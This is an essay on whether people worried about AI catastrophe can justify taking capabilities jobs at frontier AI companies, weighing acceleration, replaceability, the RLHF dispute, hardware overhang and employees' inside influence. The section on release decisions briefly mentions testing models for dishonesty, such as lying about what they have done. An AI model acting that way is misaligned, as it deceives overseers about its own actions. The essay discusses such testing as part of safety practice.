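# Whether people who want AI to be safe can justify working to make it more capable

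## What the question is and why people disagree about it

Many people who work on artificial intelligence believe that future systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Some of them take jobs that help build more capable systems, and they defend this partly by saying that they expect to push their employer towards caution. People in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, have long disagreed about whether this defence is sound.

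In a typical case, an engineer who thinks there is a real chance of an AI catastrophe gets an offer from a leading AI company to work on making its next model more capable. She would rather the whole industry slowed down, but she leans towards accepting because turning down the job wouldn't slow it, and from inside the company she could argue for longer testing or a later release.

People with much the same fear of AI have made opposite choices about working at the companies that build it. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model picks up most of its abilities by learning from huge quantities of text. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026). He resigned on 9 September 2026. In his post announcing it,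 which Antonin (2026) reproduces in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Researchers had quit with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that it was new for important staff still at the company to endorse one.

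In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and explains why he went to work at Anthropic anyway. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, wrote an open letter to his former students and colleagues in October 2026, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He asks them to quit, but grants that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks.

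So people who fear AI are on both sides of the dispute. The kind of job also matters. Hubinger and Carlsmith took safety roles, while Coxon's job, like the engineer's, was to make models more capable, which is much harder to defend.

### Where capabilities work ends and safety work begins

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to let AI systems do more, or to make them cheaper or faster to build. Safety work is work whose main aim is to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

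Capabilities work covers more than research. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours advises people who want their work to do good. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) counts sales, marketing, fundraising and human resources among the roles that mostly help a company succeed and so speed up its progress. On that view, the vast majority of jobs at a frontier company are capabilities work.

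One of those two definitions depends on a project's effect and the other on its aim, so a single project can satisfy both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Human raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. Many researchers regard this as an alignment technique because it makes a model more likely to do what people ask. It also made chatbots good enough to sell. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, Rogero (2025) treats this example as a warning to anyone who plans to do only safety work at an AI company. A decent reply is that the method makes a model more useful without greatly improving its understanding of the world, and many people think the danger comes from that understanding. But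 useful products attract investment, which pays for the next, stronger model.

Tests for dangerous abilities are a less obvious case. Suppose a safety team writes a test of whether a model can plan and carry out a long task without supervision, because the team wants to be warned if it can. An engineer at the same company can use that test as a target, repeatedly adjusting the model and keeping whatever raises the score. Rogero gives no example of a company doing this, but observes that nothing about such a test prevents it.

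The distinction between safety and capabilities work is still clear in some cases. Anyone would count making the training of large models more efficient as capabilities work, unlike protecting a model from theft. The unclear cases make it hard to choose between alignment projects, but the engineer in the example can't use them as a defense, because the job is explicitly to make models more capable.

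### The justification as a chain of claims

The engineer is counting on inside influence, which is a change in a company's decision that would not have happened without a particular employee or group of employees. If she argues for a delay that her managers had already decided on, she has had no inside influence, even if the meeting went well.

Her justification, spelled out, comes to five claims:

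1. My work adds little danger.
2. I can change decisions.
3. Pressure on the company will not cancel that influence.
4. The job will not change my aims.
5. Taking part is permissible.

The first claim concerns acceleration, which means making AI reach a given level of capability sooner. People usually support this claim by appealing to replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work if she had declined. The second claim concerns inside influence, and Rogero flatly rejects it for anyone joining now.

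Race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to cut precautions because rivals may get ahead, could undermine the third claim. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety. If he is right, the engineer could persuade the company to adopt a precaution, only for it to be dropped a month later in response to a competitor's release.

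The fourth claim is that she will not undergo value drift, a change in a person's aims or beliefs caused by surroundings and incentives rather than by arguments she would have accepted beforehand. The fifth claim is moral, and it can be false even if the other four are true. Someone may do more good than harm and still be complicit, meaning morally responsible for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else.

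The argument fails if any of its steps fails. If her work adds a lot of danger, modest influence won't make up for it. If she can't change decisions, or competition reverses the changes she wins, she has only helped make AI more capable. If the job changes her aims, she may use her influence for something other than safety. And if taking part is wrong whatever its effects, good effects can't justify it.

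Someone can be fairly confident of each claim and still be overconfident that all five are true. If she is 80% sure of each and treats them as independent, she should be about 33% sure of all five (0.8 to the fifth power). But the claims are not independent. Leaders who already care about safety make both the second and third claims more likely, so the true figure could be considerably higher. A defender can also say that she doesn't need to be certain, since a small chance of changing a very important decision may be worth a lot. That is fair, but she has to weigh that chance against the harm from the work, which is just as great if she never gains any influence.

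Two of the links are also in tension. A junior engineer can plausibly say that her work makes little difference to the pace of AI, but she is unlikely to be asked whether to release a model. In the first version of its guide, 80,000 Hours told readers that they probably wouldn't influence many specific decisions unless they were very senior. Yet seniority in a capabilities team usually comes from being good at capabilities work. The engineer therefore needs a lot of influence over decisions even though her own technical work barely affects the pace of AI. This is possible, but she should be able to say how it would happen.

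The fourth link differs from the others in that the engineer may not notice when it breaks. If her views drift, so will her estimates of how dangerous her work is and how much good she is doing, so the argument will look as sound to her as ever.

There are other reasons to take such a job, and not all of them depend on this chain. Some people want to learn skills they can use elsewhere, or to earn money to give away. Carlsmith, whom Anthropic hired to work on the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, mainly expects his own work to help. A safety researcher's results can also be valuable even if no executive takes her advice. Founders apply the engineer's argument to a whole company, reasoning that if someone will build the technology anyway, it had better be someone responsible.

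### What eleven experts said in 2022

The disagreement predates the resignations of 2026. *Anonymous advice*, published by 80,000 Hours in October 2022, collects answers to the question of whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that also advance capabilities. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whom it considered especially well informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven replied, and it published their answers anonymously and in full, with light edits.

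Three of them reject capabilities work almost outright. One's rule of thumb is "don't advance capabilities; and if you have to ...". This respondent had considered the engineer's argument. On this view, influence over colleagues is a real but second-order benefit, far outweighed by the first-order effect of hastening the catastrophe. Joining also does cultural harm, because every conscientious person who joins weakens the signal that conscientious people would send by refusing.

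The same expert uses invented numbers to explain why time matters so much. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study and 10 years with it, and humanity has only five years between building such a system and someone misusing it. Waiting for human-level AI before starting then guarantees failure. The work has to start well before the AI arrives, and acceleration shortens that period. Another of the three objects most to publishing advances or showing off results that draw more people and money into the field. The third argues that a talented researcher who picks safety over capabilities helps in two ways, by slowing capabilities work and speeding up safety work.

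Six respondents accept capabilities work, but under very different conditions. One allows it where there is a big benefit of some other kind, but adds that "you should by default be skeptical". A second would let early-career people take technical jobs to learn, while warning against senior roles in fundraising or in generating excitement about a company's results. A third thinks a complete solution to alignment will need some research that also advances capabilities, so somebody has to do it. A fourth says it depends on the kind of work, and would avoid anything that removes a bottleneck to human-level AI unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards on its use.

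The respondent whose answer is most relevant to the engineer distinguishes joining to learn from joining to lobby for safety. The respondent thinks joining to learn is fine if people take precautions against value drift, such as keeping friends who worry about AI. Joining to lobby is a good idea for someone in a very senior role, but a bad idea for someone in a junior one. By that standard, most people who receive an offer should not accept it to gain influence.

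The last of the six proposes a threshold. This person thinks the most important factor is whether the few leading companies can trust each other enough to agree on rules. On this view, an employee who honestly lowers by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it has made a significant contribution. A tenth of that might be too little to justify capabilities work, and ten times as much would be more than enough. This effect seems hard to measure, but most versions of the argument don't specify how much influence would be enough.

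The remaining two think people worried about AI exaggerate the harm. One agrees that speeding up capabilities is bad, other things being equal, but holds that "the marginal impact of an engineer or researcher is usually small" and easily outweighed by other benefits. This respondent thinks employees should spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well and the rest acting as part of the company's conscience, since colleagues listen to criticism from strong performers. The other argues that much of the good safety researchers do comes from influencing the organisations around them, and wants people who understand the risks spread throughout the field.

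The two extremes disagree about the first of the five claims. The three refusers think acceleration does so much harm that influence could hardly make up for it, while the two optimists think one person adds little to it. The six in the middle mostly disagree about the kind of work, the seniority of the role and the risk of drift. Hardly anyone addresses the third claim. None of the eleven discusses at any length whether competition would undo what an insider had achieved, the point Benton and Coxon pressed hardest when they left Anthropic about four years later.

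The answers show the range of positions informed people held in 2022. The split of three, six and two does not show how common each position was, because 80,000 Hours picked the respondents by hand, partly for their differences, and half of those it asked did not reply. Because the respondents were anonymous, readers also can't tell whether any of them worked at a frontier company or owned part of one.

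80,000 Hours has since become less hopeful about influence as a reason to join. In its June 2023 guide, which drew on the survey, it listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security among the main attractions of these jobs. In the rewritten guide of August 2024, it dropped that item and advised that influencing a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a role. But in late 2026 its podcast host, Wiblin, called for more staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak out, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He judged the record of such pressure impressive for the effort behind it. These positions are compatible, because people already inside may have influence worth using even if the prospect of influence is a poor reason to join.

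By November 2026 the argument was largely about whether worried employees should quit in protest or stay and fight, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026) described it as unresolved. It may be hard to resolve partly because people don't choose sides on the arguments alone. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, distinguishes the inside game of building trust and seeking compromises with the companies from the outside game of public pressure. A sensible movement would mix the two, but he argues that people instead sort themselves by local incentives, and that too many play the inside game because it has had more of the money and status.

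## How much one worker speeds up AI, and whether a replacement would do the same

The engineer's first claim is that her work adds little danger. The main danger is acceleration. If her work makes powerful AI arrive a day sooner, everyone trying to make it safe has a day less to prepare. So she needs some idea of how many days of preparation her work would remove, and how many of those would be lost anyway if someone else took the job.

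### How a job speeds up AI

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a model with 5% less computing power. Her company can then train a slightly better model on the same chips, so she has sped up AI directly. Most other jobs speed it up through money. Sales staff bring in revenue, fundraisers bring in investment, and the company spends this money on chips and researchers. A popular product also prompts rivals to build their own version, so work at one company can speed up several. 80,000 Hours points out that leaks and published research spread progress too. But companies compete for the same chips, staff and investors, so some of one company's gains are losses for its rivals.

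80,000 Hours thinks the technical jobs that speed up AI most are in scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Better model designs, other algorithmic improvements and better data may also matter a lot. It rates post-training, the later work of tuning a model and building applications on it, as less harmful, though good products still bring in money for the next model. That judgement dates from August 2024 and is no longer a good reason to choose post-training. A month later OpenAI released o1-preview, which owed much of its skill at maths and coding to reinforcement learning after the initial training.

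A fundraiser may speed up AI more than any engineer. If she brings in a billion dollars that would otherwise have gone into property or oil, that pays for a lot of chips. But if the money would have gone to a rival AI company, she has mostly just moved it from one AI company to another.

Alignment research can also speed up AI when it makes models easier to sell. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of it still reduces risk on balance, but says people disagree sharply about which research does. Security staff who stop thieves from copying a model probably speed up AI very little.

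### The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-documented argument about how much one person sped up AI concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in the deeper problems with it. He argues that someone had to make the simple version work first, and that more ambitious safety proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same parts.

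He later said he would "wildly guess" that he was among the 100 people who sped up AI the most in those years, though not among the top ten. He estimated that he accounted for a few tenths of a percent of the period's progress and might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

A critic in the comments, whom Christiano calls Oliver, thought the damage was far greater. ChatGPT had just come out, and he estimated that it had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He also doubted that others would have done the work anyway, since the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked.

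Christiano replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference to the model. He said ChatGPT took off because it was a chatbot that anyone could use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He was also sure that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without Christiano. The critic didn't find this example convincing, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI.

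Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano accepted that. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the $10 billion went more directly into building human-level AI than most AI investment does, and that there was some chance of a much bigger effect on the race.

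These are guesses by two well-informed people, one of whom was judging his own work, and nobody has a way to check them. But they suggest that a few projects account for a large share of acceleration and most jobs for hardly any. It may also be hard to tell in advance which work will speed AI up a lot. As the critic remembered it, Christiano had once thought RLHF quite unlikely to have as big an effect as it had through ChatGPT.

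### Would someone else have done it?

The engineer can object that she is easier to replace than Paul Christiano. Hundreds of people applied for her job, and if she turns it down, one of them will do it. In the strongest version of this appeal to replaceability, her taking the job doesn't speed up AI at all.

80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that a replacement would do the same work. Companies make mistakes in hiring, but a job offer is still some evidence that the person chosen would do the job better than the next candidate. If the job is harmful, that person may also do more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talented people. If so, one more good candidate means more work gets done.

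If a worker turns down an AI job and her replacement comes from a rival AI company, the rival has a vacancy to fill, perhaps from a third company, and so on until someone comes in from outside the industry or a job stays empty. Her refusal slows AI down only by what the industry loses along that chain, which might be 5% or 80% of the work she would have done. 80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to treat as an important factor. That seems too hasty, because ignoring replaceability amounts to assuming that nobody would have replaced her, which is surely wrong for most junior jobs.

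New ideas are replaceable in a different way from staff. If a researcher doesn't invent a method this year, someone else may invent it two years later, so her work makes the method available two years sooner. Christiano made the same point about investment when he suggested asking how much of it ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours listed August 2024 as the date of the last substantial revision to its guide. It said it had decided on that rewrite in May 2024 because events of the previous year had made it more concerned about these companies. Its co-founder Ben Todd discussed the question in May 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, and his short answer was still "it's complicated". He called acceleration the big argument against these jobs, but thought that much of the disagreement about them comes from differing views on how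 likely a catastrophe is and whether alignment research can work at all.

### How much an extra worker adds

Even a worker whose job would otherwise have gone unfilled may not speed up AI much. One of the eleven experts 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2022 reasoned that because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, one more person would increase the size of the field by about 1/6,000.

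This understates how much the engineer would speed up AI, because most of those authors had nothing to do with training the largest models, and she would have far more computing power than a typical academic. The expert also assumed that speeding up AI today does little to reduce safety, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in the argument, but is wary of it because people can use the same reasoning to excuse unethical work.

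A better reason to expect a small effect is that researchers spend a lot of time waiting for computers. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that, in a scenario where advanced AI helps with their work, the main limit on progress would be the time it takes to run experiments. If the chips are already busy, another engineer with good ideas mostly adds experiments to the queue.

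In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model), the safety group Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times as fast. Anthropic's estimate works out at around forty times, which Redwood Research doubts.

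If the same relationship holds for small changes, 1% more research labour produces 0.2% to 0.4% more progress. A company with 2,000 researchers that hires one more adds 0.05% to its labour, which would bring its progress forward by about one or two hours a year. This estimate is very rough. An extra person probably helps less than an equivalent speedup of existing staff, because people duplicate each other's work, but an exceptional hire may be worth dozens of average ones. Companies also wouldn't pay so much for someone who saved them an hour a year unless that hour was very valuable to them, or they were paying partly to keep that person away from a rival.

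### How much influence would be enough

The engineer doesn't claim to do no harm, only that the harm is smaller than the good her influence may do. That comparison is easy to write down. Her chance of changing a decision has to be greater than

(days of acceleration she adds × risk added per day) ÷ (risk removed by the changed decision).

These figures are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose her company brings powerful AI forward by 180 days, and each of its 2,000 employees contributes equally, or 0.09 days. If a replacement would have done 70% of her work anyway, she speeds up AI by the remaining 30%, which is 0.027 days, or about 39 minutes. Suppose also that each year of acceleration adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, or about 0.0055 points a day. Her work then adds roughly 0.00015 percentage points. If changing the decision she hopes to influence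 would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk, a 0.15% chance of changing it, or about one in 700, would offset the risk she adds.

That doesn't sound like much to ask, but the requirement rises if she is a star researcher who contributes 100 times as much as the average employee. She then adds 2.7 days, close to what Christiano guessed about himself, and needs a chance of about 15%. Some senior researchers may well have that much influence, but they should be able to support such a serious claim with examples.

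Changing the inputs shows which of them matter:

| Change to the invented figures | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Nobody would have replaced her | 0.5% |
| A year of acceleration adds 10 points of risk, not 2 | 0.7% |
| The changed decision removes 0.01 point of risk, not 0.1 | 1.5% |
| She contributes 100 times the average | 15% |
| She contributes 100 times the average and the decision removes 0.01 point | Over 100%, so impossible |

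Replaceability can raise the answer only from 0.15% to 0.5% here, although it gets most of the attention in these arguments. How much she contributes and how important the decision is matter far more, because the estimate of either could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. "I might influence a decision" could mean anything from persuading executives to delay a dangerous model by six months to adding a paragraph to a report that nobody reads. With these figures, a decision that removes 0.1 point of risk makes up for about 18 days of acceleration. If ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by eight weeks, about three such decisions would be needed to offset it.

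The sum leaves out the possibility that her influence could backfire, for instance if she argues badly and makes caution look silly, so the chance she needs is net of that risk. It also leaves out the good that AI might do by arriving sooner, such as new medicines. And it treats her share separately from everyone else's, though some people object that small contributions can add up to a great harm for which each contributor is partly responsible. For all 2,000 employees to break even together, they would have to change three decisions of this size, or ten if nobody would have replaced the company either.

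An alignment researcher can do a similar calculation, with the expected value of the research in place of the changed decision. Readers of Rogero's post, which tells software engineers never to work at these companies, argued about how small that value could be. One commenter supposed that the companies have a 20% chance of building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that is safely aligned. The commenter thought that raising that chance to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person and would plainly outweigh any speed-up.

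Another commenter asked what harm would come with the extra 0.01 points. Suppose that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would solve the problem with 80% probability. The commenter said that if the new employee's work shortens their time and lowers their odds by just 0.0025 points, it has done as much harm as good.

That number follows if only one of the two groups needs to succeed and their chances are independent. Raising the company's odds by 0.01 points helps only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits would have failed, for a gain of 0.002 points. Lowering the nonprofits' odds by 0.0025 points hurts only in the 80% of cases where the company fails, for a loss of 0.002 points, which cancels the gain. If the nonprofits' chance of success is only 10%, the break-even reduction in their odds rises to about 0.011 points, so the speed-up would have to do more than four times as much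 damage to cancel the benefit.

The first commenter replied that joining does harm only under unrealistic probabilities. The commenter said the critics were assuming that companies would fail at alignment and nonprofits would succeed, which most people who worry about AI don't believe. This is a fair complaint. The 80% also assumes that the nonprofits will have time to finish if the companies fail, and they won't if the first misaligned superintelligence is fatal. None of this helps the capabilities engineer's case much, though, since her work isn't meant to raise anyone's chance of solving alignment.

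### Whether faster progress could make AI safer

So far, acceleration has counted only as a harm. Some people think it can reduce risk, and if they are right, the engineer may not need any influence to justify the work.

One of their arguments is about hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computing power for training. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, explains the worry with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, companies can suddenly train much larger models, and several years of progress arrive at once. Steady progress would have given people time to study each generation of models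 before the next.

Heninger looked for examples of such an overhang in other technologies and concluded that there were none. A reader of AI Impacts objected that progress in a technology is usually limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing builds up when the research stops. AI may be different, because it may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calculated that if three generations of chips came out during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, the same money would then buy 64 times as much computing power (4 × 4 × 4).

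The objection is a good one, but it doesn't show that working faster is safer. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates several claims that people confuse, including the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful on balance and the weaker claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it looks. Christiano made something close to the weaker claim when he defended his work on RLHF, arguing that later catching-up would "claw back most of the benefits" of going slower. If catching up cancels 80% of those benefits, the engineer's acceleration does a fifth as much harm, and her break-even chance falls from 0.15% to 0.03%. Her acceleration still does some harm, and it would be beneficial only if the stronger claim were true.

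The argument also depends on hardware improving at much the same rate whatever AI companies do. That was easier to believe when AI used a small share of the world's chips. Todd said in The Cognitive Revolution interview that AI companies have nearly used up the factory capacity they can take over from other kinds of chips, and that further growth will soon require new factories. Companies build those factories because AI makes money, so an engineer who makes AI more profitable helps pay for new chips as well as using up the existing supply. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about OpenAI, which has argued that releasing AI early gives society time to adapt. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was pursuing huge projects to produce more computing power, which casts doubt on how sincerely he held that view.

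*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, calls this case for racing ahead "a pretty bad argument". It says racing ahead would be suicidal because humanity is too far from solving alignment.

The argument also weakens as AI becomes more capable. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He therefore thinks losing a week in 2018, when few people were working on the risk, did little harm. By the same reasoning, losing a week once those systems exist would do a lot of harm. Even if his defence of his own work at OpenAI is sound, it may not justify joining in late 2026, when the systems are far more capable and many more people are working on safety.

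The other argument is that a careful developer should build powerful AI first. 80,000 Hours accepts that speeding up an unusually responsible company, if one exists, could reduce risk even if powerful AI then arrives sooner. Todd wouldn't entirely rule out joining a more safety-conscious company to help it win the race.

The same invented figures give a rough test. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percentage points lower if the careful company wins. A day of acceleration adds 0.0055 points of risk, so to offset this, each day has to raise that company's chance of winning by about 0.11 points. That seems achievable in a close race, where ten days would have to raise the chance by only about 1 point. But if the careful company is just 0.5 points safer, each day has to add more than a full point, which is hard to believe even in a close race. 80,000 Hours expects commercial pressure to make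 the companies behave more alike, which would shrink this difference in safety. Rivals will also respond to the careful company's progress. If they speed up too, powerful AI still arrives sooner, and the careful company may gain no lead.

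## How one employee can change a company's decision

The engineer's second claim is that she can change decisions. With the invented figures above, an average employee needs about a one-in-700 chance of changing an important decision, and a star researcher needs about a 15% chance. Whether she has that chance depends on what she would do, so it helps to follow one example, the decision whether to release a new model.

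Companies differ in how they decide whether to release a model, but a simplified version of the process has five stages. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and for bad behaviour, such as lying about what it has done. They write a report on the results. Someone recommends releasing the model, delaying it or adding safeguards. Executives decide, and the board may review their decision.

Much of the evidence on what employees can do at these stages comes from the wider technology industry. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on teams meant to make technology companies build AI responsibly. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) is based on a 2022 survey of 115 people, mostly software engineers, about ethical concerns they had experienced at work, and on interviews with 21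 of them.

Neither study can show how often employees change a company's decision. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Widder and colleagues looked for people with concerns, and only one of their 21 interviewees worked at a big technology company at the time. Few of the concerns were about human extinction. But both studies describe in detail how people tried to change a decision and what stopped them.

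### From a test result to a release

The employee who chooses a model's tests can have a lot of influence, because executives can't react to a problem nobody looked for. For example, if nobody checks whether the model tells the truth about its own actions, its dishonesty won't delay the release.

Even good tests fail to change decisions if they come too late. The ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study said that product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before launching it, when fixing anything serious meant missing a deadline. Sam (a pseudonym), who had left a big technology company for a nonprofit, said that people weren't hostile to her suggestions but told her there wasn't time before the launch.

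Writing the policy gives an employee influence that lasts longer. Someone has to decide what test result is acceptable. One interviewee recommended software that measures how well a model works for different groups of people, and engineers asked him whether they had to reach a score of 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer. At a frontier AI company, the answer belongs in the safety framework, the published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An employee who gets a clear threshold into that document can affect every later release, including those she never hears about in advance. But the company can rewrite the document, and an executive who wants to launch can dispute whether the model crossed the threshold.

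Executives need someone to explain the results, which gives experts some power, especially if they have numbers. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, drew on 75 interviews with people who work with technology and found that some AI ethics work had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and quantification. Executives will probably give more weight to a measured rate of deception than to a researcher's feeling that something is wrong with the model.

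A warning can also fail because the company demands numbers to support it. James, a doctoral student who had been an intern at a big technology company, told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company went on favouring whatever kept users engaged. Someone worried about an AI catastrophe would find it even harder to produce such evidence, because the harm she wants to prevent has never happened.

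Most of the ethics staff had no power to order changes, so they relied on persuasion. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, found out who had the most influence on a product team and made sure the right people attended when he presented his results. Kate rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead told teams she was there to help them make a better product. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees was worried about surveillance and wanted his employer to stop trying to identify people from photographs. He persuaded the company to build a system that only checks whether two photographs show the same person, by pointing out that the team was understaffed and this would be easier.

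In each of these cases the company had its own reason to agree. The engineer can use the same method when a precaution would make a model more reliable. But she would rather the whole industry slowed down, and she can't present that as an improvement to the product. Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve when they challenged something the organisation was committed to. One engineer at a payday lender thought raising his concern was pointless because it amounted to asking the founders to close the business.

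Influence that depends on personal relationships is also easy to lose. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. Each such reorganisation can undo months spent winning over a manager.

Once a decision reaches the executives, most employees have little say in it. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. Of these, 81% said that the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced the company's products "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and at large firms the figure was 85%. This is discouraging for junior staff who want to change a decision, but it also means that the few people a chief executive listens to could have a great deal of influence. Giving developers more power wouldn't necessarily produce decisions the public likes. Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping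 AI from within*, found that AI developers' values differ significantly from those of the broader public.

An employee who can't persuade anyone can still refuse to do the work or to approve it. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on hospital software, thought rushing out an update would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he wasn't going to do it, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Another interviewee found that rounding off location data would wrongly deny some people insurance, and he had a fix ready. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

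Refusal works best when the company has nobody else to do the job. One interviewee doubted that his employer could finish a project after he resigned, because he was the only competent software developer on it. By contrast, a survey respondent who had turned down a contract on ethical grounds said the company hired someone else.

If the engineer is easy to replace, her work adds little danger, but her refusal also does little to hinder the company. For her refusal to matter, she has to become hard to replace, and then her everyday work speeds up AI more. Someone who must approve releases under the company's rules is in a better position, because her power to block one comes from her post and doesn't depend on her skill at building models. But executives can overrule her or give the post to someone more agreeable.

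She also can't count on colleagues to refuse with her. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 74% of developers said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). More than half had regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company. The question about building the feature was hypothetical, and an engineer who fears an AI catastrophe may be more stubborn than most. Still, her manager can probably find a colleague to replace her.

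The board can overrule the executives, but it learns about the model mostly from them and the staff who report to them. An employee who thinks the board is getting misleading information can write to it directly. If that fails, she can warn people outside the company.

### Staying in order to raise the alarm

Some people plan to tell the world if their company is about to do something terrible. They think each company should have somebody inside who will do this, and that it may justify a job whose other effects are bad. Rogero, who advises against all such jobs, has some sympathy for the idea but gives three reasons to doubt that it will work.

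Access to sensitive information depends on seniority. AI companies worry about leaks, and Rogero expects them to tell fewer people as the stakes rise. Some senior employees already say in private that they would blow the whistle if they saw an imminent danger, and a new recruit is unlikely to see anything they don't.

Rogero also thinks that an employee can usually give such a warning only once. Even if the law stops the company from firing her, the company can move her away from sensitive work. She therefore has to save her warning for the right moment, which she may miss while waiting for stronger evidence.

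The remaining doubt is about the evidence. There may be no single event that anyone would recognise as the point of no return. Rogero thinks there is already plenty of evidence that the companies are taking unreasonable risks, and it hasn't been enough to stop them. Evidence that convinces an engineer may look to a politician like a technical dispute between colleagues.

Dave, the trust and safety worker, had faced a small version of this at a previous company, where he had started the work on AI ethics. He realised that if a problem came up around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would effectively have to be the whistleblower. He had no protection, and nobody acknowledged the stress this caused him, so he left. His departure presumably made it less likely that anyone would raise the alarm.

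These doubts are more convincing as reasons not to join than as reasons to leave. A senior researcher who sees unreleased models has already solved the problem of access. Not everyone who gives a public warning loses their job, either. Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he publicly agreed with Coxon. But he was giving his opinion of a risk that people were already discussing, and an employee who revealed a secret about a particular model could expect a much worse reception.

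Rogero thinks even less of a milder plan, in which an employee quietly keeps trusted friends informed about important developments. The employee would still see only what her rank allowed, and confidentiality rules would limit what she could share.

### Whether a capabilities job gives more influence than a safety job

Some people who fear AI think they can do more good on a capabilities team than on a safety team, because the people who build the product have the real power. Interviews by Ali and colleagues partly support this view. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, and ethics staff had to ask them for the time and money to test a model. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice president would support her team when it opposed a launch.

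The same researchers interviewed a director at a big technology company, whom they call Siva, to learn how people outside ethics teams see them. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

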